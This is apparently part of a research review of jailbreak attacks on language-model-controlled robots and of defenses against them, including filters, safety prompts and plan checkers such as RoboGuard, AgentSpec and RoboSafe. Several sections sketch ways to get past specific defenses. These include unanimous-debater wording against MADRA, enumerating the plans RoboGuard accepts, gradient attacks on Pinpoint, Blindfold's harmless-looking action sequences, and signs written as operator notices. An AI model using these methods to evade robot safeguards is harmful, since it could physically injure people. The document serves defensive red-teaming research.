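Every filter prevented some harm, and the text-only version of Llama Guard cut it by more than half while rarely blocking a safe request. Wang and colleagues rank it first of twelve configurations on an average of five measures. Because the average includes speed and usefulness, the filter could rank first even though it let through two harmful instructions in five.

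MADRA's 5.7% false positive rate shouldn't be paired with its 22% pass rate, because they come from runs with different planners and probably different debaters. A more lenient set of debaters would pass more attacks and block fewer safe requests.

Both classifiers let through more harmful instructions when they were also given the robot's camera image. The pass rate rose by about 15 points for Llama Guard and by more than 30 for EMBGuard, with both planners. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image dilutes the warning signs in the text because it shows mostly ordinary household objects.

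EMBGuard's benchmark result may have a more specific cause. Its training examples include scenes in which an action becomes safe because the hazard is gone, like the plant without the power strip. If the robot's camera is facing a wall when the instruction arrives, the hazard is out of view, and EMBGuard may have learned to classify that as safe. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the model can miss a danger outside the frame, such as a lit stove. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a tester could compare episodes in which the dangerous objects were visible with those in which they weren't.

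The image also reduced false positives, so the classifiers may simply have become more lenient. Wang and colleagues also had both classifiers check the finished plan instead of the instruction, which helps test this explanation. With the GPT-4o planner, adding the image cut EMBGuard's false positive rate from 31% to 19% and the share of attacks it stopped from 62% to 34%. If a developer had kept the text-only version and ignored a random 38% of its alarms, the false positive rate would also have fallen to 19%, but the classifier would still have stopped 39% of the attacks. The image therefore made EMBGuard worse at telling harmful plans from safe ones. By the same calculation, Llama Guard did slightly better with the image, stopping 34% of attacks compared with 30% for the text-only version with alarms ignored at random, which is consistent with a simple shift toward leniency.

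Llama Guard was also less accurate on plans than on instructions. On the robot, the text-only version blocked 2.7% of safe instructions but 22% of safe plans, and it let slightly more attacks through when it checked the plan. Wang and colleagues think that a list of low-level actions looks riskier out of context. In Chi and colleagues' chatbot tests, the filter raised fewer false alarms on replies (1.6%) than on prompts (5.2%), and they recommend checking both. Evidently, results for chatbot replies can't be assumed to hold for robot plans.

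### The Google prompt under replay

RoboJailBench tested the Google prompt on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Each cell of the table below shows the attack success rate without the prompt, then with it.

| Images | Contextual jailbreak | Safety misalignment | Conceptual deception | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 11% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 37% → 31% | 17% → 9% |
| RH20T | 43% → 19% | 30% → 7% | 99% → 100% | 69% → 68% |
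| RoboVQA | 47% → 29% | 11% → 3% | 96% → 100% | 78% → 76% |
| Robo2VLM | 21% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 29% → 8% | 25% → 12% |
| PhysicalAI-AV (driving) | 1% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 98% → 100% | 70% → 82% |
| RJB-Instructions | 7% → 2% | 8% → 2% | 94% → 93% | 81% → 76% |

The safety prompt worked best against attacks that matched its wording, such as contextual jailbreaks, which use fictional settings. Conceptual deception, which doesn't rely on fiction, still succeeded 93–100% of the time on four of the six datasets.

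The averaged security rate also hides the result for the most effective attack. On RoboVQA, the average improved from 42% to 48%, even though that attack's success rate rose from 96% to 100%.

The rise from 70% to 82% for RoboPAIR on driving images is weak evidence that the prompt made the model more vulnerable. The test used 100 images, and the 12-point difference is only about twice its standard error. With 24 comparisons in the table, one difference of that size could easily occur by chance. Repeating the run a few times would show whether the effect is real.

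The prompt didn't make the model overcautious. Acceptance of harmless goals rose on five of the six datasets and fell only from 93% to 90% on the sixth. Prompts that ask a model to look for risks have caused many more refusals of safe tasks. In Wang, Zhao and Zhang's tests, a prompt asking GPT-4o to reason about safety step by step raised its rejection of plain hazardous instructions from 70% to 93%, but also raised its rejection of safe instructions from 0% to 24%. ThinkSafe typically made planners refuse about half the safe tasks, and in some cases 70%.

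### What an adaptive test should look for

None of the simulator or RoboJailBench results came from a physical robot or from an attack search with access to the filter or safety prompt. An adaptive test would need a different target for each design.

An attack on a trained classifier targets its decision boundary, where a small change in the input turns "unsafe" into "safe". Chi and colleagues used a search to cross Llama Guard's boundary in chatbot conversations. It is fairly safe to infer that their attack would also work on robot instructions, since the filter and the kind of input are the same. It is much less certain that the planner would still carry out the harmful task.

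The simulator results suggest a starting point for such a search. With the GPT-4o planner, 67% of the conceptual deception prompts got past the text-only Llama Guard, but only 25% led to harm, so most of the failed attacks failed after passing the filter. The attacker could start with one of these prompts and restore the missing details one at a time, rather than try to disguise a blocked prompt. After each change, the filter's score would show whether the prompt still passes, and the plan would show whether the harm has returned.

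A tester of EMBGuard should vary the robot's viewpoint as well as the wording, because the verdict depends on what is in the camera's view. The tester should also decide whether the attacker can read EMBGuard's description of the hazard, because it would show the attacker which object to leave out of the next attempt. Hiding the description from the planner too could make the robot less useful. In Choi and colleagues' tests, planners chose the right precaution 90% of the time when the risk type and hazard were correct and 28% when both were wrong.

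An attacker can get an instruction past MADRA without winning a debate, even though three debaters and a critic examine each instruction. In the published algorithm, the debate ends as soon as all the debaters give the same verdict, regardless of the critic's scores. The attacker therefore needs only a wording that all three debaters accept on first reading, and can use the number who accept each attempt, from 0 to 3, as a score to guide the search. The debaters are told to judge explicit wording and avoid imagining hazards, which should make such a wording easier to find.

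The algorithm and prompts suggest this weakness, but no robot experiment has measured it. Such an experiment would be affordable, since at MADRA's reported five cents per debate, trying 100 wordings for each of 300 harmful goals would cost about $1,500, plus the attacking model and the planner.

An adaptive attack on Pinpoint has to target the planner's internal state. It must find an instruction whose middle-layer activations the classifier labels safe but which still leads the later layers to produce a harmful plan. An attacker with the planner's weights could use gradients for both parts. POEX already uses gradients to steer a planner's last layer, so adding Pinpoint's classifier to the calculation seems feasible, but this too is an inference. Testers should also include commands that are harmful only because of what is nearby, since Pinpoint concentrates on the instruction and may have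 little information about a danger that appears only in the robot's map.

A safety prompt is the easiest of these defenses to test adaptively, because the attacker has only one model to fool. Some direct evidence comes from small open models used as robot planners, where POEX's search against a safety prompt more than doubled the rate of executable harmful plans. For large commercial planners, the evidence still comes from text systems, where adaptive attacks have defeated prompts that add warnings or mark untrusted text.

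A tester could run RoboPAIR again with the Google prompt installed, using the same models and the same number of rounds. The results on DROID and Robo2VLM would be the most informative. Replayed RoboPAIR prompts succeeded only 9% and 12% of the time on those datasets, so the Google prompt looks strongest there and a new search has the most room to raise the success rate.

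## Plan checkers and action monitors

Plan checkers and action monitors evaluate what the robot is about to do, so rewording a request isn't enough to get past them if the resulting actions stay the same. They can still fail if their rules don't cover the harm, or if they block so much that the robot becomes useless.

Three of these defenses, RoboGuard, AgentSpec and RoboSafe, have results from other teams as well as from their developers. RoboGuard checks whole plans, and the other two check single actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing rules about an agent's actions. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a monitor in which a vision-language model writes the rules while the robot works. The table shows how the developers tested each defense. Only RoboGuard's developers attacked the defended robot itself.

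| Defense and setting | Prompts in the developers' test | Did the attack use the defense? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard, simulation | Fixed template; replayed RoboPAIR prompts | No | 1 and 2 |
| RoboGuard, simulation | RoboPAIR run on the guarded robot | Yes | 3 |
| RoboGuard, physical robot | Plain requests; replayed RoboPAIR prompts | No | 2 |
| AgentSpec, simulation | Plain hazardous instructions | No | No attack |
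| RoboSafe, simulation | Plain hazardous instructions; contextual jailbreak template | No | 1 |
| RoboSafe, physical arm | Two hazardous tasks | No | No attack |

The catalog by Liu and colleagues lists several other designs. In PROTEA, a separate language model reviews the plan. SafeGate uses a logic solver, LogicGuard uses a critic based on temporal logic, and SafeDec restricts which actions the model can output. SafeGate's tests included a real robot, while the catalog lists only simulation for the other three.

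### How RoboGuard checks a plan

Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a list of the robot's function calls and some safety rules written in ordinary language. In their main tests, Ravichandran and colleagues used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

While the robot runs, a GPT-4o model reads the rules, the calls and the current world model. It never receives the user's instruction, so an attacker can't sway it with a made-up story. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model.

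This model works through the rules step by step and turns each one into constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In this notation, G means "always", F means "eventually" and ! means "not". If the map shows a person on a sidewalk, for example, the rule against harming people might produce

G(!goto(sidewalk)),

which means that the robot must never go to the sidewalk. RoboGuard joins the constraints from all n rules into one formula:

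φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.

Ordinary code then converts φ_safe into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them, and feeds it the plan one action at a time. The sidewalk constraint needs two states, "no violation so far" and "violated". The action "go to the road" leaves the automaton in the first state, while "go to the sidewalk" moves it permanently to the second. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may execute the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard returns φ_safe in place of the plan, and the robot has to act within those constraints. Wang and colleagues describe a rejection as sending the planner back to write another plan.

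RoboGuard repeats the check as the map changes. In one physical trial, the map was still empty when a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore, since exploring was harmless. Once the robot had found someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard generated a constraint that stopped the robot from driving at them.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies φ_safe, whatever plan the planner proposes. This is an advantage over a filter that relies on a language model's judgment, because no prompt can make the automaton accept a plan that breaks the constraints.

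The theorem doesn't prove that the constraints rule out everything harmful. Ravichandran and colleagues say that safety depends on how well the generated constraints match the designer's understanding of safety. A language model writes those constraints, so only testing can show how good they are. In their experiments, the failures came from missing or inadequate constraints, usually because the harm depended on the order of events or on a subtle fact about an object. In some trials, for instance, the model had to recognize that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

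One of the patterns in the model's own instructions shows how a constraint can fall short. To stop the robot from obstructing a place a, the instructions suggest

G(goto(a) → F(!goto(a))),

which means that whenever the robot goes to a, it must eventually do something other than go to a. Suppose a is an emergency exit. The automaton would reject a plan that ends with the trip to the exit. But it would accept the same plan with "inspect the exit door" added at the end, because inspecting is a different action, even though the robot would still be parked in front of the door. The theorem holds in both cases. This weakness follows from the formula and is not a reported failure, and the model might also generate another constraint that forbids the inspection.

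The constraints also depend on the map. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised world model would cause safety failures.

### The attack on the guarded robot

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on the GPT-4o-based SPINE planner with the seven harmful behaviors from the original RoboPAIR study. These were finding the most harmful place for a bomb, blocking an emergency exit, finding a weapon, knocking a shelf onto someone, entering a dangerous area, spying on a person and colliding with a person. They wrote ten versions of each request and tried all 70 prompts in randomized versions of each of three environments (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor), for 210 trials per attack. Where a behavior made no sense outdoors, they substituted a similar one, such as blocking a road.

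The adaptive attacks ran RoboPAIR against the guarded robot for five rounds, with GPT-4o as attacker and judge. Four versions gave the attacker different levels of access. In the most limited one, the only feedback it received was whether RoboGuard had rejected the plan. Even this attacker's instructions explained RoboGuard's general design and advised looking for parts of the map that the constraints left open instead of inventing new fictional settings.

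| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Replayed RoboPAIR prompts | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adaptive: accept or reject only | – | 2.5% |
| Adaptive: also sees the world model | – | 2.9% |
| Adaptive: also sees the constraints, reasoning and verdict on each action | – | 3.8% |
| Adaptive: sees all of these | – | 5.2% |

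The second and third adaptive versions each add one kind of information to the first, and the last adds both. RoboGuard didn't stop the planner from completing any of the safe tasks.

Full access roughly doubled the success rate compared with replay, from about five successes in 210 trials to about eleven. These counts are approximate. The published figures presumably average several runs, because a rate of 0.2% is less than one success in 210. The increase is small compared with that for the language-model defenses described earlier, many of which went from near-zero attack success to more than 90%.

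Another experiment tested how much RoboGuard depends on the model that writes the constraints. In the office-building environments, RoboPAIR succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step and 12.8% when it wrote the constraints directly. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, made no difference when the model reasoned first but raised the attack's success rate to 25.7% when it didn't. These rates correspond to 3, 9 and 18 successes in 70 trials.

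The theorem applied to all of these versions, including the one that failed a quarter of the time. A developer who skipped the reasoning to save time, or switched to a weaker model, would keep the mathematical guarantee but could lose much of the protection.

Ravichandran and colleagues also replaced the rules to suit two other settings. A disaster-response robot had to avoid hazards and stay out of first responders' way, while a construction robot had to respect privacy and avoid harming people. Across the two settings, RoboPAIR's success rate fell from 97.5% to 2.5%, with one unsafe behavior getting through. But the rules clearly covered the harmful requests in each setting, so the test couldn't show what happens when no rule mentions the harm.

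### How hard the attackers tried

Ravichandran and colleagues did more to test their defense than most developers of the defenses described so far. They ran the attack through the finished defense, gave the attacker access to the defense's internal state and published the worse result. In their abstract, however, they write that RoboGuard reduces the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3% under "worst-case jailbreaking attacks". That figure holds for the replayed prompts and the two weaker adaptive attacks, but the rate was 5.2% when the attacker had full access.

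The attacker also had few tries at the guarded robot, at most five per trial, because the attack was limited to five rounds. The published figure of 15 model queries per attack equals three per round, so it apparently includes calls to the attacker's own models. For comparison, the search attack by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 queries to succeed even against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro.

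Ravichandran and colleagues argue that attackers bear an extra burden because adaptive attacks use more tokens than the defense does. RoboGuard used about 4,300 tokens per check, while the attacks used between 20,500 and 52,500. But even the largest attack used only about as much text as a short novel, and an attacker can stop once one prompt works, whereas the robot's owner has to run a check on every plan, including harmless ones.

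The attacker was also general-purpose, consisting of RoboPAIR with extra information and a few paragraphs of advice. This makes the test grade 3, although the attacker with full access had the knowledge of the defense that grade 4 requires.

The constraints don't depend on the user's prompt, which a tailored attack could exploit. With the same map and a temperature of zero, they should be nearly the same every time. An attacker who can see them could therefore first look for harmful plans that the automaton accepts, then search for a prompt that makes the planner produce one. If the robot has 30 possible actions, there are 27,000 three-step plans, and ordinary code could run them all through the automaton without querying the robot. RoboPAIR has to search for the plan and the prompt at the same time by rewriting prompts.

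A tester should also look closely at calls that include free text. The robot can send a question to a vision-language model when it inspects an object, and it can write an answer to the user. A constraint that forbids entering a particular region is easy to write, but it is harder to write one that covers every question or answer that might reveal private information about someone.

The published rates are averages over all seven behaviors, so they could hide a serious weakness in one of them. The roughly eleven successes at full access might be spread across several behaviors. If they all came from one, as PAIR's five successes on the Jackal did, the attack would have succeeded in about 37% of that behavior's 30 trials.

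The physical trials used 35 harmful prompts, with five versions of each request. Replayed RoboPAIR prompts succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, and the robot completed all ten safe tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues think RoboGuard did better in the physical trials than in simulation because they could create harder scenes in the simulator. They didn't run an adaptive attack on the physical robot, so the perfect score comes from a grade 2 test.

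### RoboGuard in other teams' tests

Two other teams tested RoboGuard with replayed prompts and reported much weaker results. Their tests differed from the original in almost every respect.

| | Developers' simulation | Household benchmark | RoboJailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | GPT-4o directing a wheeled robot | GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2 controlling a household robot | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 |
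| Harmful goals | Seven behaviors, mostly threats to people | 300 household hazards | 18 kinds of harm |
| Surroundings | Maps built by a robot, then randomized | Simulated rooms | One image per goal, turned into a map by a vision-language model |
| What counts as success | The attack gets unsafe behavior past RoboGuard | The harm happens in the simulator | The guarded system and the undefended model both accept the prompt |

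In the household benchmark by Wang and colleagues, RoboGuard's bypass rate was 82% with the GPT-4o planner, but harm still fell from 48% to 24%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the bypass rate was 93% and harm fell from 42% to 24%.

These figures are inconsistent if the bypass rate is, as defined, the share of harmful episodes in which the defense never intervened. With DeepSeek, RoboGuard would then have intervened in only about 7% of episodes, so it could have prevented harm in at most 7%, but the harm rate fell by 18 percentage points.

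Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's replanning, which they say steers the robot away from harm even when RoboGuard doesn't detect a violation at first. That would explain the numbers if the team counted an episode as a bypass whenever RoboGuard rejected one plan and accepted a later one. Connecting RoboGuard to the planner may also have changed the plans in some other way. Checking the logs of individual episodes could settle the question. Without that check, we can't conclude that RoboGuard failed to notice 82% of the attacks. The harm rate is more reliable, and at 24% it is still far above 5.2%, the worst result for the complete RoboGuard in its developers' own tests.

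RoboGuard's rules may explain part of this difference. None of its three original rules forbids breaking a vase or pouring water on a laptop, so if Wang and colleagues kept those rules, many of the household hazards would have fallen outside them. RoboGuard blocked only 3.3% of safe instructions with the DeepSeek planner. But its own processing took 7.6 seconds per safe task with the GPT-4o planner, and the guarded robot took 2.8 times as long overall.

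For RoboJailBench, converting the percentages that Yeke and colleagues report to counts and adding up all six datasets gives the following totals.

| Attack | Prompts the undefended model accepted | Of these, prompts that also got past RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual deception | 444 | 444 |
| Safety misalignment | 53 | 53 |
| Contextual jailbreak | 129 | 114 |
| RoboPAIR | 332 | 212 |

RoboGuard didn't stop any of the conceptual deception prompts, which describe a harmful act in harmless-sounding words. This is surprising because the model that writes RoboGuard's constraints never reads the request, so rewording the request shouldn't make a harmful plan any harder to catch.

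One possible explanation is that the harm was no longer visible in the plan. Yeke and colleagues report that words such as "boiling" and "violently" sometimes disappeared when the system translated a prompt into robot calls. If a call specifies only that a cup be placed on a table, the plan looks the same whether the robot sets the cup down gently or slams it. They attribute the missing words to RoboGuard, but in the original design the planner writes the plan and RoboGuard only checks it. Some of the reworded requests may also have become harmless.

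The setup probably made RoboGuard weaker as well. Yeke and colleagues used its default rules for 18 kinds of harm, including some, such as hateful conduct, that have little to do with where a robot drives. They extended its list of calls, designed for a robot that moves around and inspects things, to include picking up and placing objects. They also added patches and fallbacks for badly formed constraints. If a fallback dropped a constraint the code couldn't read, RoboGuard would have let more plans through. RoboGuard accepted all 590 benign goals, which is consistent with it having few usable constraints.

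RoboGuard did much better against RoboPAIR's prompts on some datasets. On the 90 scenes that Yeke and colleagues created, RoboPAIR's success rate fell from 81% to 31%, the largest drop on any dataset. On two of the robot-arm datasets, it fell by only one or two percentage points. RoboPAIR pushes the planner to use specific robot calls, so its prompts may produce plans that name a place or object covered by a constraint, though this explanation is untested.

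The reduction also seems to have depended on the type of harm. Among the 90 new scenes, the number of successful RoboPAIR prompts fell from 13 to 1 out of 15 for illegal activity, but only from 17 to 9 out of 25 for ethical and social offenses. The groups are small, but the difference is consistent with the rules covering some harms better than others.

These results are consistent with the developers' 5.2%, but they suggest that the figure applies to one robot with a good map and rules that cover the attacker's goals. An attacker who can choose a goal the rules don't cover may not need an adaptive search.

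### AgentSpec and the choice of rules

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example from Wang, Poskitt and Sun, the rule triggers when the robot is about to pour something. The check looks up the target in a list of things that are safe to wet, such as houseplants. If the target isn't on the list, the response is to stop the robot. Other responses include asking the user, performing a substitute action, or having a language model reconsider the plan. The checks are ordinary code and take about a millisecond.

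Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on hazardous instructions from SafeAgentBench, without any jailbreak text. The agent carried out between 0% and 79% of these instructions without AgentSpec, depending on the type of hazard, and none with it. The share of safe tasks completed fell only from 59% to 54%.

They wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks in the same collection. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous cases, and the pouring rule alone covered 96. To limit overfitting, they used a tenth of the hazardous cases to develop rules and the rest for testing. But both parts come from the same collection and contain many similar hazards, so a rule that works on one will probably work on the other. The perfect score shows that the language can express good rules for known hazards, but it is much weaker evidence about hazards that nobody had in mind when writing the rules.

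They also had OpenAI's o1 model write ten rules after seeing 25 examples. The results are harder to interpret because the paper describes 95.56% both as the rules' precision and as the share of risky cases they stopped. It also gives a recall of 70.96%, which would mean the rules missed 29% of the unsafe cases, if recall has its usual meaning. One rule about lit candles didn't check whether the robot was holding one, and another didn't block putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. A third banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

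Other teams got very different results with AgentSpec. *RoboSafe* also tested it on plain SafeAgentBench instructions, and three GPT-4o agents still carried out 61–74% of the unsafe tasks with AgentSpec running, compared with 83–86% without it. In the household benchmark, AgentSpec reduced the harm rate from 48% to 36% with the GPT-4o planner and from 42% to 32% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

Differences in the rules and agents tested could help explain the gap between 0% and 74%. AgentSpec is a language for writing rules and the software that enforces them, so any test score depends on the particular rules used. Without a defense, the agents in the *RoboSafe* tests completed 95–97% of safe tasks, while the one used by AgentSpec's developers completed only 59%. A rule written for one agent's action names could also fail silently on an agent that formats its actions differently.

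Changing the wording of the attack made little difference to AgentSpec. In RoboSafe's tests, agents guarded by AgentSpec carried out 64–71% of unsafe instructions with the contextual jailbreak template added, about the same as without the template. In the household benchmark, AgentSpec's bypass rate stayed between 79% and 83% across all five attacks with the GPT-4o planner. The bypass rate for Llama Guard, a text-only filter, ranged from 15% to 67% on the same attacks, because its decisions depend on the wording.

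Testing AgentSpec against five kinds of jailbreak prompt therefore mostly measures the same gaps in its rules five times. An adaptive tester should search for harmful goals and actions that no rule covers, by looking for actions without a trigger, dangerous objects missing from a list, and harm that the listed properties don't capture. Even the pouring rule, which is fairly strict because it forbids every target that isn't on its list, would apparently allow the robot to water a houseplant above a power strip, since it checks only what the robot is pouring onto.

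AgentSpec's strength is that it barely reduces the robot's usefulness. In the household benchmark with the GPT-4o planner, it blocked only 3.4% of safe instructions, and the robot completed 64% of safe tasks, compared with 65% without a defense. However, it prevented only about a quarter of the harm.

### RoboSafe and the cost of blocking

RoboSafe tries to avoid the need for handwritten rules. Before each action, a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the developers' tests) lists the visible objects and their properties. RoboSafe then searches its memory for similar situations, ranking each stored example m by

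S(m) = ω · [0.6 · (similarity of the actions) + 0.4 · (similarity of the contexts)].

The weight ω keeps the more common safe examples from crowding out the dangerous ones. The model receives the three best matches and writes a safety check as a short piece of code, which RoboSafe runs. For instance, if the robot is about to turn on a microwave with a fork inside, the code should detect the fork and block the action.

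A second part of RoboSafe checks the actions the robot has already taken. At the start of a task, the model identifies which actions must happen in a particular order or within a certain number of steps, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot breaks one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then lets the robot continue.

In the developers' simulations, three GPT-4o agents carried out an average of 84% of unsafe tasks without a defense and 5% with RoboSafe. RoboSafe also lowered their completion of safe tasks from 96% to 89%. With the contextual jailbreak template, the agents carried out 87% of unsafe tasks without a defense and 5% with RoboSafe. On longer tasks that required safe timing, RoboSafe raised the share of safe plans from 10% to 37%.

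The developers also ran two demonstrations on a small robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. In one, the arm picked up a knife, and RoboSafe stopped it before it swung the knife. In the other, the arm picked up a wooden block, and RoboSafe stopped it before it dropped the block on a figure lying below. Neither the simulations nor the demonstrations included an adaptive attack.

Tests on the household benchmark confirmed that RoboSafe prevents harm, but they also showed that it blocks most safe instructions. With the GPT-4o planner, RoboSafe reduced the harm rate to 5.75%, the lowest for any defense tested, but it blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11% of safe tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the harm rate was 15%, and RoboSafe blocked 75% of safe instructions.

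A low harm rate means little if the robot hardly does anything, so the table shows how much of the original harm and how much of the original useful work remained with each defense running.

| Defense and test | Harm remaining | Safe tasks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| RoboSafe, developers' test | 6% | 92% |
| RoboSafe, household benchmark, GPT-4o planner | 12% | 17% |
| RoboSafe, household benchmark, DeepSeek planner | 36% | 34% |
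| AgentSpec, household benchmark, GPT-4o planner | 74% | 98% |

Shutting the robot down at random would block harmful and useful work at the same rate. RoboSafe did only slightly better than that with the GPT-4o planner and no better with DeepSeek, although it was excellent at distinguishing harmful from useful work in its developers' test.

Differences in how the two teams set up RoboSafe could explain much of this. The benchmark lists RoboSafe as a text-only defense, but the original design relies on camera images to identify objects and their properties. A model without images of the scene might block most actions as a precaution. The developers also tested agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, while the benchmark's planner wrote the whole sequence in advance. Finally, the developers took RoboSafe's eight starting examples from SafeAgentBench, which they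 also used for testing, though they kept the training and test portions separate.

The speed measurements also differ. The developers report that RoboSafe increased the time to check and execute an action from 0.13 to 0.15 seconds. Wang and colleagues found that its checks took 22.8 seconds per safe task, more than those of any other defense they tested. This difference is too large to be explained by the fact that a task involves several actions.

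The benchmark also shows that an action monitor can intervene and still fail to prevent harm. When POEX attacked the GPT-4o planner, RoboSafe failed to intervene in 4.01% of episodes, but harm occurred in 4.35%. So in at least one episode, the robot caused harm even though RoboSafe had intervened. RoboSafe may have acted too late, or the corrected plan may also have been harmful.

RoboSafe's developers say that it resists the contextual jailbreak because it reasons from what the robot sees and does, independently of the attacker's prompt. However, it also uses the user's instruction to search its memory and work out the timing rules. An adaptive attacker could therefore write text aimed at RoboSafe's own model as well as at the planner. RoboGuard prevents this kind of attack on its own model. The fixed template hardly tests for such attacks because it was written to fool planners.

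RoboSafe's memory also needs testing, because the new safety checks it stores as it works only have to run without errors, and a check that runs can still contain a bad rule. A tester could give the robot a series of tasks without clearing the memory between them, and see whether the early tasks make RoboSafe more likely to allow a harmful action later.

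## Attacks through scenes, maps and sequences of harmless-looking actions

Nearly every robot attack described so far comes through the user's instruction. A list of attack prompts fixes both the wording and the route of attack, so a defense can stop every prompt on the list without being tested against a misleading sign, a false map or a harmful task split into harmless-looking steps. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge this limit in RoboJailBench, where each test case is one instruction and one still image. To test an attacker who reacts as the scene changes, they would need a simulator that keeps supplying new images.

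Liu and colleagues sort attacks by the first part of the system that the attacker can influence directly, and they count twelve such entry points. The user's instruction is one, and others include text in the robot's surroundings, its sensors, its map, its memory and messages from other robots.

### Harm built from harmless-looking actions

*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* introduces Blindfold, an attack that is still delivered through the instruction but never states the harmful goal. The attacker plans the steps in advance and asks for a series of ordinary actions, such as picking up a phone, going to the oven and putting the phone inside. To refuse, the planner has to work out the combined effect of the actions.

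The attacker first observes the room. A small open model, which the attacker runs and has already jailbroken, then breaks the goal into actions. Blindfold rates the whole series for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, removes each action in turn, and rates what is left. The key action k is the one whose removal lowers the rating most:

k = argmax over t of [ F(π) − F(π without action t) ],

where π is the series of actions and F is the harm rating. Blindfold surrounds this action with harmless ones to hide its purpose. Ordinary code then checks that the robot could carry out each step, for example that its gripper is empty before it picks something up, and returns any errors to the small model. All of this happens before the attacker contacts the robot, which receives a single finished prompt.

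The main tests used 187 harmful instructions in VirtualHome, a household simulator. Every planner had a safety-prompt defense that checked both the instruction and the plan. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, with and without parts of the attack. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Attack on GPT-4o | Got past the defense | Of these, led to the intended harm | Harm, as a share of all attempts |
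|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful instruction | 27% | 26% | 7% |
| Blindfold without the cover actions | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Blindfold without the feasibility check | 88% | 42% | 37% |
| Full Blindfold | 93% | 78% | 72% |

The 72% is approximate, because the paper elsewhere gives execution rates of 60–75% for all its planners, which doesn't fit the 78% here.

Blindfold's developers also tested the attack on GPT-4o with three other defenses. It got past Llama Guard 86% of the time and past SafeDecoding, which changes how the model chooses its words, 89% of the time. VeriSafe, which checks the model's output against formal rules, did best but still let 77% through. The developers don't report how many of these attempts led to harm. They had designed the cover actions after studying how a safety-prompt defense caught simpler versions of the attack. They didn't tune the attack to any of these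 three defenses, so a tailored attack might do better.

The researchers also tested Blindfold on a real robot arm with a GPT-4o planner. Of 20 harmful instructions, 18 got past the safety prompt and the arm carried out 12. The arm's built-in limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles stayed on throughout. For safety, the researchers used a toy for a person and water for a toxic liquid, but told the planner that the person and the toxic liquid were real. They also gave the planner the objects' coordinates, so the test shows whether the planner would comply more than whether the robot could have done the tasks unaided.

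Nobody seems to have run Blindfold against RoboGuard, AgentSpec or RoboSafe, but their designs suggest where it might succeed. Its cover actions shouldn't help against a rule that forbids something outright, since one violation is enough to reject the plan however many harmless steps surround it. They could help against a rule about what has to come before or after an action. Blindfold also refers to the dangerous object indirectly where it can. A checker that looks for the object's name in each action could miss it, while one that tracks what the robot is holding would have a better chance of catching it.

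### Signs and notes in the camera's view

An attacker may not need to instruct the robot directly, because planners that accept images can read text in the scene and sometimes obey it. An instruction filter that checks only the user's request would miss this attack because the request is harmless. Giving the filter the camera image would let it see the text, but doing so made filters let more attacks through in the household benchmark.

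Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a robot arm's table with a printed note on it and asked three models to plan a fruit-sorting task from the photographs. They tried 20 notes and counted an attack as successful if the plan followed the note. Attacks succeeded in 27% of trials with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The models only wrote plans, so the arm never moved.

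The averages combine notes with very different success rates. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while those presented as system, operator or safety notices succeeded 57–80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user phrased the task. In almost every successful attack, the model mentioned the note in its reasoning. It had read the text and treated it as an order, so better vision alone wouldn't help.

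Samarakoon and colleagues then tested three defenses on the same notes:

| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Safety prompt telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second model call comparing the plan with the user's command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Masking all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

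The 6.7% attack success rate on GPT-4o with the safety prompt understates the risk from an adaptive attacker. When the user's command stated the full sorting rule, two of the notes still succeeded every time. Those 60 trials account for about half of the remaining successes, and an attacker who knew this would use only those two notes. Masking stopped every attack, but it would also stop a robot from reading a medicine label. The study didn't include notes designed to escape the text detector, and Samarakoon and colleagues leave optimized attacks to future work.

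In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimized their signs but tested no defense. Their attacker knows the system prompt, can query the same model beforehand, and can put a sign where the vehicle's camera will see it, but cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software. The search first builds a collection of promising wordings, then adjusts the sign's wording and appearance together. It scores each sign on several photographs because the attacker can't know which view the camera will capture.

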